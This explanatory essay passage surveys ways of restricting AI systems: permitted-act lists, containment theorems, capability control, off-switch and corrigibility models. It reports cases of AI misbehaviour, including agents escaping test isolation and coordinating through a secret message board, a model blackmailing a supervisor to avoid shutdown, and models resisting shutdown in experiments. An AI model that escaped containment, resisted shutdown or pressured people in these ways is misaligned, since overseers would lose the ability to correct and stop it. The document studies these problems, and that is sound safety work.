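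These figures are probably too pessimistic, because routes resemble each other. If the 500 routes fall into ten kinds, and the rule writers either cover or miss each kind as a whole, the chance of covering everything rises back to 0.90. A host can use this by basing her rules on broad facts, such as "a minor is holding wine", which covers the low table, the cousin and the mother's glass together.

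A machine that searches for the best plan chooses its route deliberately rather than at random. If a rule closes 499 of 500 routes, the machine will take the open one every time, so a rule that blocks 99.8 percent of the routes may prevent none of the violations.

### Permitted acts and limited results

Arbital concludes that a machine should work only within categories that people have approved, instead of choosing from everything that isn't on a list of bad things. Progent's lists of allowed tool calls work this way. If the host permits her robot to carry drinks to adults, carry snacks to anyone and collect empty glasses, it is not allowed to leave wine on a low table, even though she never thought to forbid that.

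A strict list of permitted jobs also rules out every good act she didn't think to include. In the earlier comparison with special machines, the general robot did worse on the listed jobs but made up for it by completing 60 percent of the unexpected ones. The strict list reduces that 60 percent to zero, which makes the general robot the worse choice, at least in performance.

The host can get some of this back by writing broader permissions, such as "carry any object to any adult". The robot could then return a lost scarf, but it could also bring car keys to a guest who has had five drinks. As a permission becomes broad enough to cover useful acts she hasn't foreseen, it also starts to cover harmful ones.

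Permitted acts can also combine to produce a forbidden result. With 20 permitted acts, there are 20⁶ = 64 million sequences of six, and nobody has checked most of them. Lending a guest a chair and opening a window may both be permitted, but the host would not want the robot to put the chair under an open upstairs window with toddlers in the room.

People can limit a result without foreseeing every way the machine might cause it. If the host's agent can spend money only from an account that holds $500, it can't lose more than $500 through that account, whether it falls for a false invoice, misreads a price or pays the same bill twice. But the limit also applies to legitimate payments. After paying the caterer $480, the agent can't pay the florist until the host adds more money.

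Money is easy to count, but other results are much harder to define. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", which is one short word for people but covers a very complicated set of molecules. A host can forbid the robot to upset anyone, but no sensor reliably detects that result. A limit also has to act before the result is final, as the water tank's shield does when it blocks the valve from opening above 93 liters.

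| Kind of rule | What the designer must foresee | What she gives up | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Every route to the harm | Little permitted work | Small, closed settings, or harms she can afford to discover one at a time |
| Permitted acts | Every useful job | Jobs she didn't list | Repeated work where a mistake is serious, such as paying bills or handling medicine |
| Limited results | The result, and the signs that it is near | Work that comes close to the limit | Anything she can measure in time, such as money, speed or a child holding wine |

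A more capable machine finds more ways around a list of forbidden acts. If it is limited to a list of permitted acts, it also finds more harmful ways to combine them, but it can't use an act that isn't on the list unless it can get around the checking program. The $500 limit holds for any machine that can't get at more money. As the machine improves, the designer therefore has less reason to worry that she has overlooked something, and more reason to worry about whether the program, the sensors and the account are secure.

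### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Limiting a machine's effects in general, not just its spending, would require predicting what it will do. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program could do this for a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Their argument uses a result from the 1930s about what computers can calculate.

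The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will ever finish when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it Halt. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program P and uses Halt to predict whether P would finish if it ran on its own text. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is that P would finish, and stops if the prediction is that P would run forever. When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts. This contradicts the assumption that Halt is always correct, so Halt cannot exist.

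Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would solve this problem. Let Harm(R, D) be a program that determines whether running program R on input D will harm people. For any program T and input I, they define another program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two steps:

1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

HaltHarm's second step happens only if its first step finishes, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. The detector could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the detector cannot exist. The paper defines containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise, which requires the detector. It concludes that containment in this sense is impossible for a machine that can run any program, receive any input, and perform at least one harmful act.

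Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. A checker could run the program until it stopped or returned to an earlier memory state, which would mean the program would repeat forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so this method is impractical.

A better reply is that a designer doesn't need a checker that gives the right answer for every program. She can use one that sometimes answers "don't know", and run only the programs that it has proved harmless. Given HaltHarm and some difficult T, the checker doesn't know, the program doesn't run, and nobody comes to harm. If S is the set of all harmless programs and V is the set that the checker approves, she needs

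V ⊆ S

so that everything it approves is harmless. The theorem means that V can never equal S for a checker that always finishes. Some harmless programs will always be left out. The designer pays for undecidability in lost work, and not necessarily in safety.

She can also make programs easier to check by restricting how she writes them. If every program has to stop after a million steps, the checker can find out whether a program finishes sooner by running it for a million steps.

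Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They think this can't help with superintelligence, because people would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, with powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input. Their theorem doesn't establish that a machine simple enough to verify couldn't do such work. They may well be right about that, but it is a judgment about which machines would be useful.

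The designer can also check actions instead of programs. The shield for the water tank only looks up each proposed action in a small model, and this check always finishes. Such a check is harder to apply to an epidemic, because nobody has a model of everything a new vaccine might do to ten million people. Vaccines designed by humans pose the same problem, and people deal with it through trials.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the *busy beaver* problem to illustrate how hard even simple programs are to analyze. The problem is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. The record holder among very simple machines with five states stops after 47,176,870 steps. They report that about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Mathematicians working together online resolved the last of these cases in 2024, so a problem with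 no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. But for machines with six states, the record that Alfonseca and colleagues cite is over 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

The theorem also has little to do with intelligence. An ordinary computer with a harmful device attached meets its conditions, and so does a household robot that can run any program and drop a knife. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs on connected machines without a formal guarantee of safety. Because the theorem applies equally to these machines and to a superintelligence, it can't show that restrictions weaken as capability grows.

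Greater capability might even help. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a designer could require the machine to prove that its plan obeys the rule and have a small, simple program check the proof. A better machine would find proofs for more of its plans, so the designer could approve more of them without trusting the machine more. This is close to Aguirre's hope for guaranteed wrappers and has the same limit, since the proof covers only what the rule and the model of the world include.

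*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that filters outside a language model can't by themselves guarantee that it is safe. A Gresham College lecture (2026) argues similarly, though less formally, that verification alone can't control general-purpose systems because people can use them in so many unpredictable ways, so their operators rely on filtering, monitoring and human involvement in decisions.

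### Controls on ability and controls on motive

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how long such measures would last. He distinguishes *capability control*, which limits what a machine can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes what it tries to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists the main forms of capability control, and most of the restrictions in the earlier examples fit one of them.

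| Method | Example | How a more capable machine might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: limit its contact with the world | A robot that can't leave the kitchen | It needs some contact to be useful, and may do a lot with a little |
| Incentives: make cooperation pay | A penalty for serving wine to a child | It may find something worth more than the penalty, or doubt that people will deliver the reward |
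| Stunting: limit its abilities or information | A model trained without texts on nerve agents | It may infer the missing facts from others |
| Tripwires: shut it down if it crosses a line | An alarm on the medicine cabinet | It may notice the alarm and avoid it |

According to *Superintelligence 20*, the same group's summary of a later chapter, Bostrom regards capability control as a short-term measure and expects that people will eventually have to select the machine's motives. The argument about unblocked routes helps explain why. A robot that doesn't want children to drink wine has no reason to use the low table, so nobody needs to have foreseen that route.

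He doesn't recommend relying on motives alone. *Superintelligence 14* reports that he concludes the question is which combination of methods suits the situation. IEET, a technology think tank, published an account of the book that says he thinks either kind of control has to be in place before a machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the machine might be too powerful for people to restrict.

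The reading group's notes also warn that a restricted machine does less than it could, so a less careful developer's unrestricted machine may overtake it. In that case, capability control, rather like slowing down AI research, would be useful while people look for a better solution but wouldn't be a solution itself. The notes also suggest this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted machine might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might help people reach a safer position.

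Some readers found Bostrom too quick to give up on simple controls. Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, thought Bostrom paid too little attention to ways of cutting a machine's power, including shutting down the power station if necessary. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expects engineers to keep correcting machines that make bad decisions, and finds it hard to imagine them building one that nobody could alter. Both assume that people will notice the problem in time and that the machine will not stop them.

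The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes an objection that implies some restrictions could get stronger as machines improve. He thinks a machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand their morality very well. Its designers could then choose some admirable people, all dead so that the machine couldn't influence them, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Today's camera-based bolt needs an exact definition of serving wine to a minor, but the machine Davis describes could apply the vague rule to the low table, the cousin and the mother's glass without further instructions.

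One commenter in the reading group replied that if the designers identify these people by the books about them, the machine could rewrite the books. Davis's proposal also requires the machine to follow the rule as well as understand it. A con man may understand his victim's moral standards perfectly without acting on them. The proposal is therefore a control on motive, and a host who can't see or change the robot's motives can't use it as a restraining bolt.

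### Ordinary permissions and human approval

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that designers can make a lot of progress without solving any of these problems. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that people have always had to delegate work to others whose interests differ from theirs, and that many of the methods they use will work for AI agents.

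Lee has little confidence in approving every step as a safeguard. When he used Claude Code, an agent that writes programs, it kept asking for permission to run commands he didn't understand. He got tired of this and gave it blanket permission for many of them. He found it more useful that the agent could access only the files in one directory. Other coding agents run on a separate virtual computer, where they can do anything without affecting what is outside it.

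In security engineering, the *principle of least privilege* means giving each worker access only to what the job requires. Lee points out that it is easier to apply to software than to people. An office worker does many jobs in a week, so her employer has to give her many keys, but a company can start a new copy of an agent for each task and give it only what that task needs.

Giving each copy of a general machine only the tools its task needs is an ingenious compromise between one general machine and many limited ones. The design stays general, while each copy is nearly as limited as a machine built for a single job. A copy with three tools has far fewer routes to a forbidden result than an agent with 100. But the company has to give up tasks for which nobody can tell in advance what the agent will need, and a general agent is most useful for those tasks.

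For important decisions, Lee expects organizations to keep their usual sequence of proposal, review and execution. An AI agent might design a factory in five minutes, but the factory would still take months or years to build, so a month of review would add relatively little to the total time. He thinks the review would still be useful even if the agent were much cleverer than the reviewers. A chief executive who looks at the blueprint may realize that she forgot to mention something she wanted, which the agent could not have known however intelligent it was.

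This reasoning works best when the work is slow and mistakes have serious consequences. One reader pointed out that nobody wants a bodyguard who has to wait for approval. Lee agreed that physical combat was among the harder cases and that armies would probably hand over some decisions to machines, with bad results. But he expected people to keep making the larger decisions, such as how many drones to send.

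In the comments at Understanding AI, another reader objected that a virtual computer confines an agent only if the agent can't break out of it, and that human approval helps only if the agent can't talk people into approving a bad plan. Human approval failed in this way when Luke Skywalker decided to take off R2-D2's bolt. Lee answered that he doesn't share the intuition that intelligence can overcome almost any obstacle. He thinks knowledge, relationships and physical resources matter relatively more, and says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence.

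Lee's methods therefore suit agents that can't defeat the software around them or the people who review their work, while Bostrom is concerned with agents that can. A company has to know which kind it has, but it may not find out until an agent escapes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet during internal tests of their cybersecurity skills, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI describes it as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models.

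OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, to analyze the period from July 7 to July 13. Their analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had first disclosed the agents' collaboration on August 5, in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

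Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they meant to harm it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion said that the agent was not trying to break things and behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI had already said that the models were acting only to solve the test problem. Their behavior fits the argument about unblocked routes, because they got around a barrier to their goal by a route that its designers had not closed.

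The incident counts against Lee's confidence in isolated computers, at least for agents with these skills. It is weaker evidence against restrictions in general, because the models were operating with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states in a heading that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and detecting an attack is not the same as stopping it. The test also gave the agents a cybersecurity problem, which is the kind of work most likely to teach a machine about the weaknesses of its own container, whereas a robot that serves snacks gets much less practice at finding them.

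Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The models had also gained access to other outside systems. CyberScoop (2026) dates the start of the behavior to May, more than two months before the breach. A tripwire is useful only if someone responds when it goes off. Kelly expected engineers to correct a machine's mistakes as they appear, which was too optimistic here, even though the mistakes occurred in the company's own laboratory.

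One incident can't show how often agents exceed their limits, or how fast the danger grows with capability. To measure that, someone would have to run weaker and stronger models many times under the same restrictions and count the violations. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the fit between what the models pursue and what people want from them) as a failure of security. The company intends to confine its agents more strictly, watch them more closely, and change how it trains them so that they are less inclined to look for a way out.

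## Keeping the machine from resisting its restriction

A machine with no wish for freedom can still work against a restriction if the restriction makes its goal harder to reach and the machine has a way to weaken it. The OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment in July 2026 were apparently only trying to pass a test. Stronger containment closes off more ways out, but a designer may also be able to remove the machine's reason to look for them.

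### Why a machine might resist

Suppose the party robot gets a reward of 10 for each delivery and has time for 20 more this evening, for a total of 200. The host carries a remote control that switches it off, and there is a 30 percent chance that she will use it halfway through. The robot would then lose 100, so its expected reward is 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 170. If it can drop the remote behind the sofa in the time of one delivery, its expected reward is 190. Hiding the remote is then part of the best policy, even though the reward depends only on deliveries.

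A bolt can give the robot a similar reason to resist restriction. A penalty for serving wine to a child applies only if the camera detects the child, so the robot can avoid all later penalties by hanging a coat over the camera.

Staying in operation helps a machine achieve almost any other goal, so philosophers call it an *instrumentally convergent* goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has put the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats his remark in reply to people who think an AI will resist shutdown only if someone programs it to preserve itself.

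In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that a machine may have several goals at once. If the robot also lost 30 points for defying the host, hiding the remote would leave it with 160, less than it would get by leaving the remote alone. Thorstad is mainly concerned with machines whose actions are about to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Such a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a machine might have, so the argument holds only if the machine cares very little about people.

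The party robot has only one goal, so it fits the original argument well. It is much less clear what goals a language model has after training on an enormous range of text and feedback.

Thorstad also examines two mathematical results. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Thorstad compares such an agent with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise change what a machine prefers, either because the machine gives weight to requests or because the request is evidence that something has gone wrong.

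Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered a trained agent in a situation it has never met. They assumed it was equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that produce the best behavior in training. There are usually many ways to keep running and only one way to shut down, so most of these reward functions favor continuing to run. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible because modern systems generalize from what they have learned. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it never saw an albino snake in training. His objection is convincing for situations that resemble the training, but a designer may not know in advance which situations those are.

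### Interruptions that don't affect learning

A robot may learn to avoid interruptions even when its reward is exactly what the designer intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains on half of the trips outside, and then someone has to switch the robot off and carry it back in. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes. A robot that could disable its off button might learn to do that instead.

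They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, not as something that happens to it in the world. The policy it follows is

θI(s) × πᴵᴺᵀ(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that its own policy picks action a in state s, and πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy that the operator imposes, such as going back inside. I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often the robot obeys one. The robot is *safely interruptible* if its own policy π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

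The limit θ has to start below 1, because a robot that never completes a trip outside can't learn what the trip is worth. The robot must therefore sometimes deliberately ignore the button. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it ignores a fraction 1/√n of the interruptions in a situation it has visited n times, which is 10 percent after 100 visits and 1 percent after 10,000.

Whether a robot is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two common methods that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward to come after each action a in each state s. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

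- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all possible next actions
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the next action the robot actually takes

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new state, a′ is a next action, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and going outside earns nothing by itself. If we ignore later work, fetching a box is worth 1 and a forced return is worth 0. When a Q-learning robot is interrupted on half its trips, it still values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it considers only the best next action. A Sarsa robot averages over what it actually does and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out for boxes and the Sarsa robot stays inside.

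Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change in *Safe-Sarsa*, which computes the target using an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when the operator has forced a different one.

De Giacomo and colleagues used a form of Sarsa in the first bolt experiments, so their agents would need a similar change. But their version adds up the rewards the agent receives over 100 steps, so replacing a single action in the target wouldn't remove the effect of an interruption partway through. A designer would probably also have to end the sum wherever an interruption begins.

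She also has to decide which interventions the robot should learn from. It should learn from a penalty for serving wine to a child, but not from the host switching it off to mop the floor. If the host switches it off because it is about to serve a child, a safely interruptible robot won't learn from the interruption, and will try again unless it also receives a penalty.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealized agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the claim, which some people have made, that any sufficiently intelligent agent would resist shutdown. Nobody could build this agent, because no computer could carry out its calculations, but the proof shows that great ability at learning doesn't by itself make an agent resist.

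Their results concern the long run, after the agent has explored a great deal. They don't know whether it is easy to adapt methods that adjust a policy directly, including one of the two that Neufeld and colleagues used in *Pac-Man*. The approach also suits unexpected interruptions better than planned ones. For example, a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again may pick up a full tray just before its nightly shutdown at two o'clock.

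### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for that person but is unsure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states explicitly that the person knows the value of the act, while the robot has only probabilities.

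Suppose the robot finds a stack of papers on the table and considers throwing it away. This is worth +10 to the host if the papers are rubbish, which has a probability of 0.6, and −10 if she needs them. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks and the host never makes a mistake, she lets it go ahead only when the papers are rubbish, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to her. It has no reason to switch itself off either, because that would give up the cases in which she approves.

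Now suppose the host gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether or not the papers are rubbish. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the act is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, the same calculation gives 20p − 10 for acting and 10p − 10e for asking. Asking is better when e is less than 1 − p, so the robot has a reason to ask only if the host is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

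| Chance that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a faultless host | Host's error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

As the robot gets better at predicting what the host wants, it has less reason to accept her control. This does her no harm in the model, since a robot that is right 99 percent of the time should overrule a host who is wrong 2 percent of the time. But the model assumes the robot's probabilities are correct. If the robot is 99 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time, it will ignore the person who could have corrected it.

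The robot has more reason to ask when the possible loss is large. Suppose the act has a 0.99 probability of being good, gains 10 if it is good, and loses 1,000 if it is bad. Acting is then worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and asking is worth 9.9 − 19.9e, where e is the probability that the host is wrong. The robot should ask even if the host is wrong almost half the time. This supports Thorstad's view that a machine that shared people's concern about catastrophes would give a lot of weight to an urgent request to stop.

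Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem of human error with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool by himself. The car should not offer him a big red off switch. For older people, they use a model in which mistakes are less common when more is at stake. The person lets an act of value U go ahead with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how unreliable she is. With β at 5, she would stop an act worth −10 about 88 percent of the time, but an act worth −1 only 55 percent of the time.

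The designer might try to keep the robot obedient by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the robot's reason to wait but lowers the value of what it does. They also find that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, which matters a great deal for a general-purpose machine.

They acknowledge two other limits: the robot makes only one decision, and the person is its only source of information. If it could learn about the papers another way, it might disable the switch, read them, and then decide. If the host errs 10 percent of the time, asking her is worth 5, but reading the papers and judging them correctly is worth 6.

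The game also assumes that the robot aims to benefit the host. A robot whose only goal is more deliveries has no reason to consider her opinion, however uncertain it is about other things. The game therefore describes what a well-designed machine would do, but not how to build one.

### Corrigibility and indifference

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagine a machine whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction, but which has to learn what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. Even if its designers told it how unhappy they were with this, it would resist being switched off, because it could then no longer drug anyone. Its uncertainty about what satisfies people doesn't help, because the designers want to correct the goal of maximizing inner satisfaction, which the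 machine doesn't doubt.

An agent is *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it. It must let its programmers change it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety devices that break, or at least report the fault. It also has to preserve the programmers' control when it alters itself or builds other machines.

To study a small part of this, they look for a *utility function*, a score for complete outcomes, that makes an agent behave properly towards a shutdown button. Let U_N be the score for its normal work and U_S the score for shutting down safely. A simple design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. Suppose the agent expects 50 from normal work. If shutting down scores 20, it gains 30 by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down scores 80, it gains 30 by getting someone to press it, perhaps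 by doing something alarming. A shutdown score of exactly 50 removes both incentives, but only until the score the agent expects from normal work changes.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way to keep the two sides equal. He was thinking of an AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator, who is ready to destroy it at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong wanted it not to care whether they went off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, an agent that takes action a receives

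- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if someone presses it

where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The correction f(a) adds the score the agent would have expected from continuing and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected score is then the same whether it continues or shuts down. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any of its score merely to make a press more or less likely.

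This success causes another failure, because until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if nobody ever will. Suppose it writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It has no reason to do the little extra work needed to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because if they keep running, the correction makes up for the fall in U_S.

The agent may also try to control when the button gets pressed. Soares and colleagues give an example in which the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given "not pressed" would be 10, and the correction would give the agent the same score after tails. The agent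 therefore builds the arm. If it had no access to the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck so that someone would press the button.

A designer would also have to define a safe shutdown. If the agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every crane immediately may endanger people nearby, while taking the building down would keep part of the agent running for days.

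Soares and colleagues are also skeptical of restraining bolts. They compare adding penalties to a badly motivated machine to installing a refrigerating element next to the heating coil of a toaster that burns bread. A machine penalized for deception would still search for the nearest unblocked strategy, and they think programmers shouldn't run such a search, even one the programmers expect to fail.

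Their argument is strong for a machine that can outwit its designers, but it is much weaker against the shield on a water tank, where the agent can only open and close a valve. For machines in between, a designer could try to remove the machine's reason to resist and keep a bolt in case that fails.

### Newer ways to make shutdown acceptable

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the machine's goal. People could get work from such a machine by switching it off only when the work was done. According to *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), this would also act as a tripwire, because a machine that escaped human control would use its freedom to shut itself down. The machine might instead do something dreadful to make people switch it off. Soares and colleagues raised this objection to setting the score for shutdown too high. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not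 so serious, though a robot might still do minor damage, such as breaking glasses, if that got it switched off sooner.

Cullen and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments Thorstad describes, try to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Their agents should prefer one run to another only if both have the same length. To measure this, they use *neutrality*:

−Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of the run and the sum covers every possible length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is highest, at 1, when the agent makes each equally likely. They also measure *usefulness*, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in a run of that length.

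In one experiment, agents learned to collect coins in a small grid, where touching a button delayed the end of the run. An ordinary agent would usually touch the button to have time for more coins. The trained agents came close to the highest possible scores on both of the experiment's measures.

Thorstad thinks a neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 99 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 99. A fully neutral agent chooses each run half the time and collects 50 on average, yet it still gets a perfect usefulness score because it does as well as possible in whichever run it gets. The loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

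If running out of power counts as the end of a run, a party robot that is neutral might plug itself in only half the time when its battery is low. The host could charge it herself, but it would be harder to find every other job in which the robot has to keep itself working.

### Whether language models accept shutdown

Researchers have tested language models by telling them to expect a shutdown. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's model Claude 4 received fictional e-mails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

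Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) studied a simpler situation in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They gave thirteen models a list of math problems, and each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs*, a summary of the work, reports more than 100,000 trials.

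Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials without an instruction to allow it. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when the instruction added that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

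Schlatter and colleagues report that some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. According to the summary, models were less likely to comply when the instruction was in the *system prompt*, the text in which a developer gives a model its general rules. This is discouraging for the many companies that put their restrictions there.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a report on a one-week attempt to repeat the experiment, describes the dispute over these results as being about whether self-preservation or ambiguous instructions explain the behavior. According to ScienceAlert, the original experimenters proposed that a drive to complete the assigned task was a more likely cause than a will to survive.

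Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind thought the models might not have understood what people wanted. According to Thorstad, they told three models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would erase the model and make way for a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when told this, so the result is good evidence against self-preservation as the cause.

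Ambiguity explains the original test well, because the models had a task to finish and no indication that shutdown took priority. It explains Grok 4's 67 percent less fully, because Grok 4 was told to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. In any case, a person who needs to stop an agent may not have time to find the clearest wording.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer too much from this experiment. The models were solving harmless math problems, every trial used the same kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4. Developers have also released more capable models since, so the resistance rates may not apply to current models.

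The experiment tested the models' disposition more than the strength of a restriction, because the models could tamper with the environment that contained the shutdown mechanism. A company can run its off switch on a separate computer that the agent isn't given access to, so it doesn't have to rely on how the agent interprets an instruction. The agent's disposition still matters, because an agent that strongly prioritizes finishing its task may look for a way to get access.

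### The moral objection

These methods treat a machine's goals as something for people to adjust. If a machine had wants of its own that mattered morally, a bolt could wrong it by frustrating them. ND-5, the *Star Wars* droid whose bolt made him follow orders while he objected aloud, would be a clear case. A designer could prevent the frustration by shaping the machine's wants so that it needed no bolt. But she would then have chosen, for her own convenience, what another being cares about, and that may also be wrong.

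The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should avoid this problem by not building such machines. She regards robots as property and points out that people choose the robots' goals. In her view, designers have a duty not to make robots to which anyone would owe moral obligations.

In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it could be permissible to create an artificial person who truly wants to do people's laundry. He reasons that humans don't choose their basic desires either, and that this person could have a good life doing what it wanted. His argument defends shaping a machine's wants better than it defends restraining the machine, since a machine needs a bolt only if it might otherwise do something else.

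Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that confining, monitoring, deceiving or altering AI systems would raise serious ethical questions if those systems had welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. They find a tension between safety and welfare, and want researchers to look for measures that serve both. Letting a restricted machine state its objections might be one such measure, because its owner could also learn from them that the restriction was faulty.
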